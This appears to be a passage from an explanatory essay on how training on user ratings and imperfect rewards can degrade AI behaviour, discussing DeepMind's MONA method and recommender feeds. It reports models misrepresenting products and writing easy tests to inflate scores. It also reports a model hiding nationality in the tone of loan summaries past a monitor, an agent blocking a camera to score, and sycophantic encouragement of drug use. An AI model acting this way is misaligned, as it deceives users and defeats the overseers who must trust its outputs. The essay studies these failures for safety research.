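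Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to misrepresent the product but won hardly any more customers, so the deception can't have helped much. Perhaps misrepresentation increased because training on sales pitches of any quality makes a model write more boldly. The main comparison, with the untrained model, can't rule this out, but a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches could.

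El and Zou checked one result on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated figure. This supports using the simulation to predict what persuades customers, but only for sales. *Moloch's Bargain* otherwise relies on a very small simulated audience. Its 20 members were characters from popular films, according to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary on deeplearning.ai.

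### Approving each step in advance

Better ratings would help with all these problems, but they fail when the person giving them can't see what is wrong. *MONA*, a method from Google DeepMind, is meant for that situation. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with every reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with:

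immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without seeing its results. The system can still learn to take steps that help in the long run, but only if the overseer understands why they would help.

For example, in one of the researchers' experiments, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which is scored by how many of those tests it passes. If thorough tests earn 0.9 and the program passes 60% of them, the total is 1.5. If easy tests earn 0.8 and the program passes them all, the total is 1.8. Ordinary training therefore favours easy tests, while MONA favours thorough ones because it compares only the scores for the tests themselves, 0.9 and 0.8.

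The experiment went the same way. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and got high scores for programs that failed on a separate, better set of tests. With MONA it got lower scores but wrote better programs.

In another test, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

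The third test was a simple game in which an agent could score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the published data to confirm the results for a version with a neural network. The agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it cheated in none and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time.

That success depended on a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, as a company would probably have to do. His best version still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. He attributes the low rate to too little training, which seems likely, since that run lasted 1,536 steps and the original runs lasted about a million.

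The approval also has to come before the outcome. When the DeepMind researchers based it on what happened after each loan summary, with a frozen copy of the model making the decision, the hidden signals came back. An assistant would presumably also lose the protection if its "approval" were calculated from users' later visits.

Even when MONA works perfectly, a system trained with it won't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't appreciate. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled experts during a match and turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

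MONA would also do little about flattery. A sycophantic reply earns its reward in a single step, as clickbait does with a myopic recommender, and the researchers say MONA can't solve this. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, MONA could remove the reward for nudging a user into a harmful act that improves her later ratings, but it could not stop the therapy model from encouraging a user who approves immediately. To prevent that, the overseer's judgement would have to outweigh or replace the user's rating, and training would then reward the model for impressing the overseer.

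### Are recommenders a useful precedent?

Feeds have affected people for longer than chat assistants have, so they may offer a preview of what assistants could do. A recommender can only put existing items in order, but its effects can be broad because users and creators respond to what it does. Reordering posts on X changed how people felt about their political opponents, and a small bonus for videos telling people to go to bed kept them up later. An assistant that can write anything has more ways to set off such responses.

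The effects in those experiments were mostly small, though, and an assistant's greater freedom doesn't prove that its effects will be larger. A better reason for the comparison is that both kinds of system can score well without achieving their goals. Twitter's ranking increased time on the site while showing people political posts they said they didn't want. Users liked OpenAI's update in a test, but it turned out to be bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it. In both cases the signal was roughly right on average, but the average didn't show where it was wrong.

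Sceptics can reply that recommenders hardly plan, so they are weak evidence about a system that pursues a goal over months. This is a good objection to treating feeds as a precedent for strategic manipulation, the danger Russell describes. It is less reassuring about harm in general, because the models that learned to target vulnerable users were trained on conversations of only one or two turns.

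Feeds would also have many of their effects on people without optimizing for anything. In simulations, users' interests drifted even when recommendations were random. A change that would have happened anyway is weak evidence that optimizing for users' reactions is dangerous. The research on assistants is better evidence because Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, and could show that the training caused the harmful behaviour. Nobody outside the companies has been able to do this for a feed.

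A third objection is that the business model causes the harm, not machine learning. Social media companies chose to maximize attention because they sell it to advertisers, and a company that sells subscriptions could choose something better. This is partly true, since OpenAI did change how it used ratings once it saw the result. But ChatGPT carried no advertisements in April 2025, and its sycophancy embarrassed the company. A company with a different business model has one less reason to choose a bad measure, but it still has to find a good one. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues implies the same for feeds.

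The comparison with recommender feeds is weakest for the parts of an assistant's training that don't depend on users' reactions. For example, a program the assistant writes either passes its tests or fails, whether or not the user likes the response. Feeds have few rewards of this kind, so their history is a poor guide to an assistant trained mostly on checkable tasks, and a better one to an assistant whose developers give increasing weight to what users like.

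### Practising on recommenders

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued that researchers worried about much more powerful AI should work on recommender systems now, because the two share technical problems. Both have to learn what people value from imperfect feedback, understand wishes expressed in ordinary language and explain their choices. They added that recommenders face constant attacks from intelligence agencies and marketers, which test a system harder than a laboratory could, and that researchers would soon learn whether an idea worked because recommenders have billions of users.

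One of their proposals was a recommender that lets people describe long-term goals, such as getting fit, and adjusts its suggestions to match. They guessed that solving the problem for recommenders might solve 1–10% of the problem for advanced AI, but said they had very low confidence that these numbers were meaningful.

They also listed ways the plan could backfire. Well-behaved recommenders might make the public trust AI too much, and the methods might then fail on more capable systems. A company able to reduce users' anger could also increase it. A system that suppressed unpleasant emotions might hide news of a genocide because such news makes people angry.

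Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, objected in the comments that Vendrov and Nixon's evidence of harm was poor. They had cited two news articles and two papers that he thought did little to support the claims. Vendrov and Nixon accepted this and added a correction in 2021, though they said their main argument didn't depend on it. Shah replied that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could be confident that a given change would help. He also thought that people whose real concern was advanced AI should work on that directly.

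Later experiments partly resolve his doubt about harm, but his advice to work on the target directly has become more persuasive. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025, so researchers who want to study AI and human feedback at scale no longer need to use a recommender as a substitute. Recommenders still have one advantage, because the companies that run them have spent years measuring what happens to users months after a change.

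The two sides also disagreed about whether recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out complex new plans. Vendrov and Nixon's side held that they can. Shah thought it more accurate to say that, in all but the largest uses of reinforcement learning, such systems repeat what worked before. His description better fits what companies have published about their recommenders. It also better fits the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which training sampled replies at random and reinforced the ones users approved of. That was enough to produce a model that encouraged drug use in the few people who would thank it for doing so.
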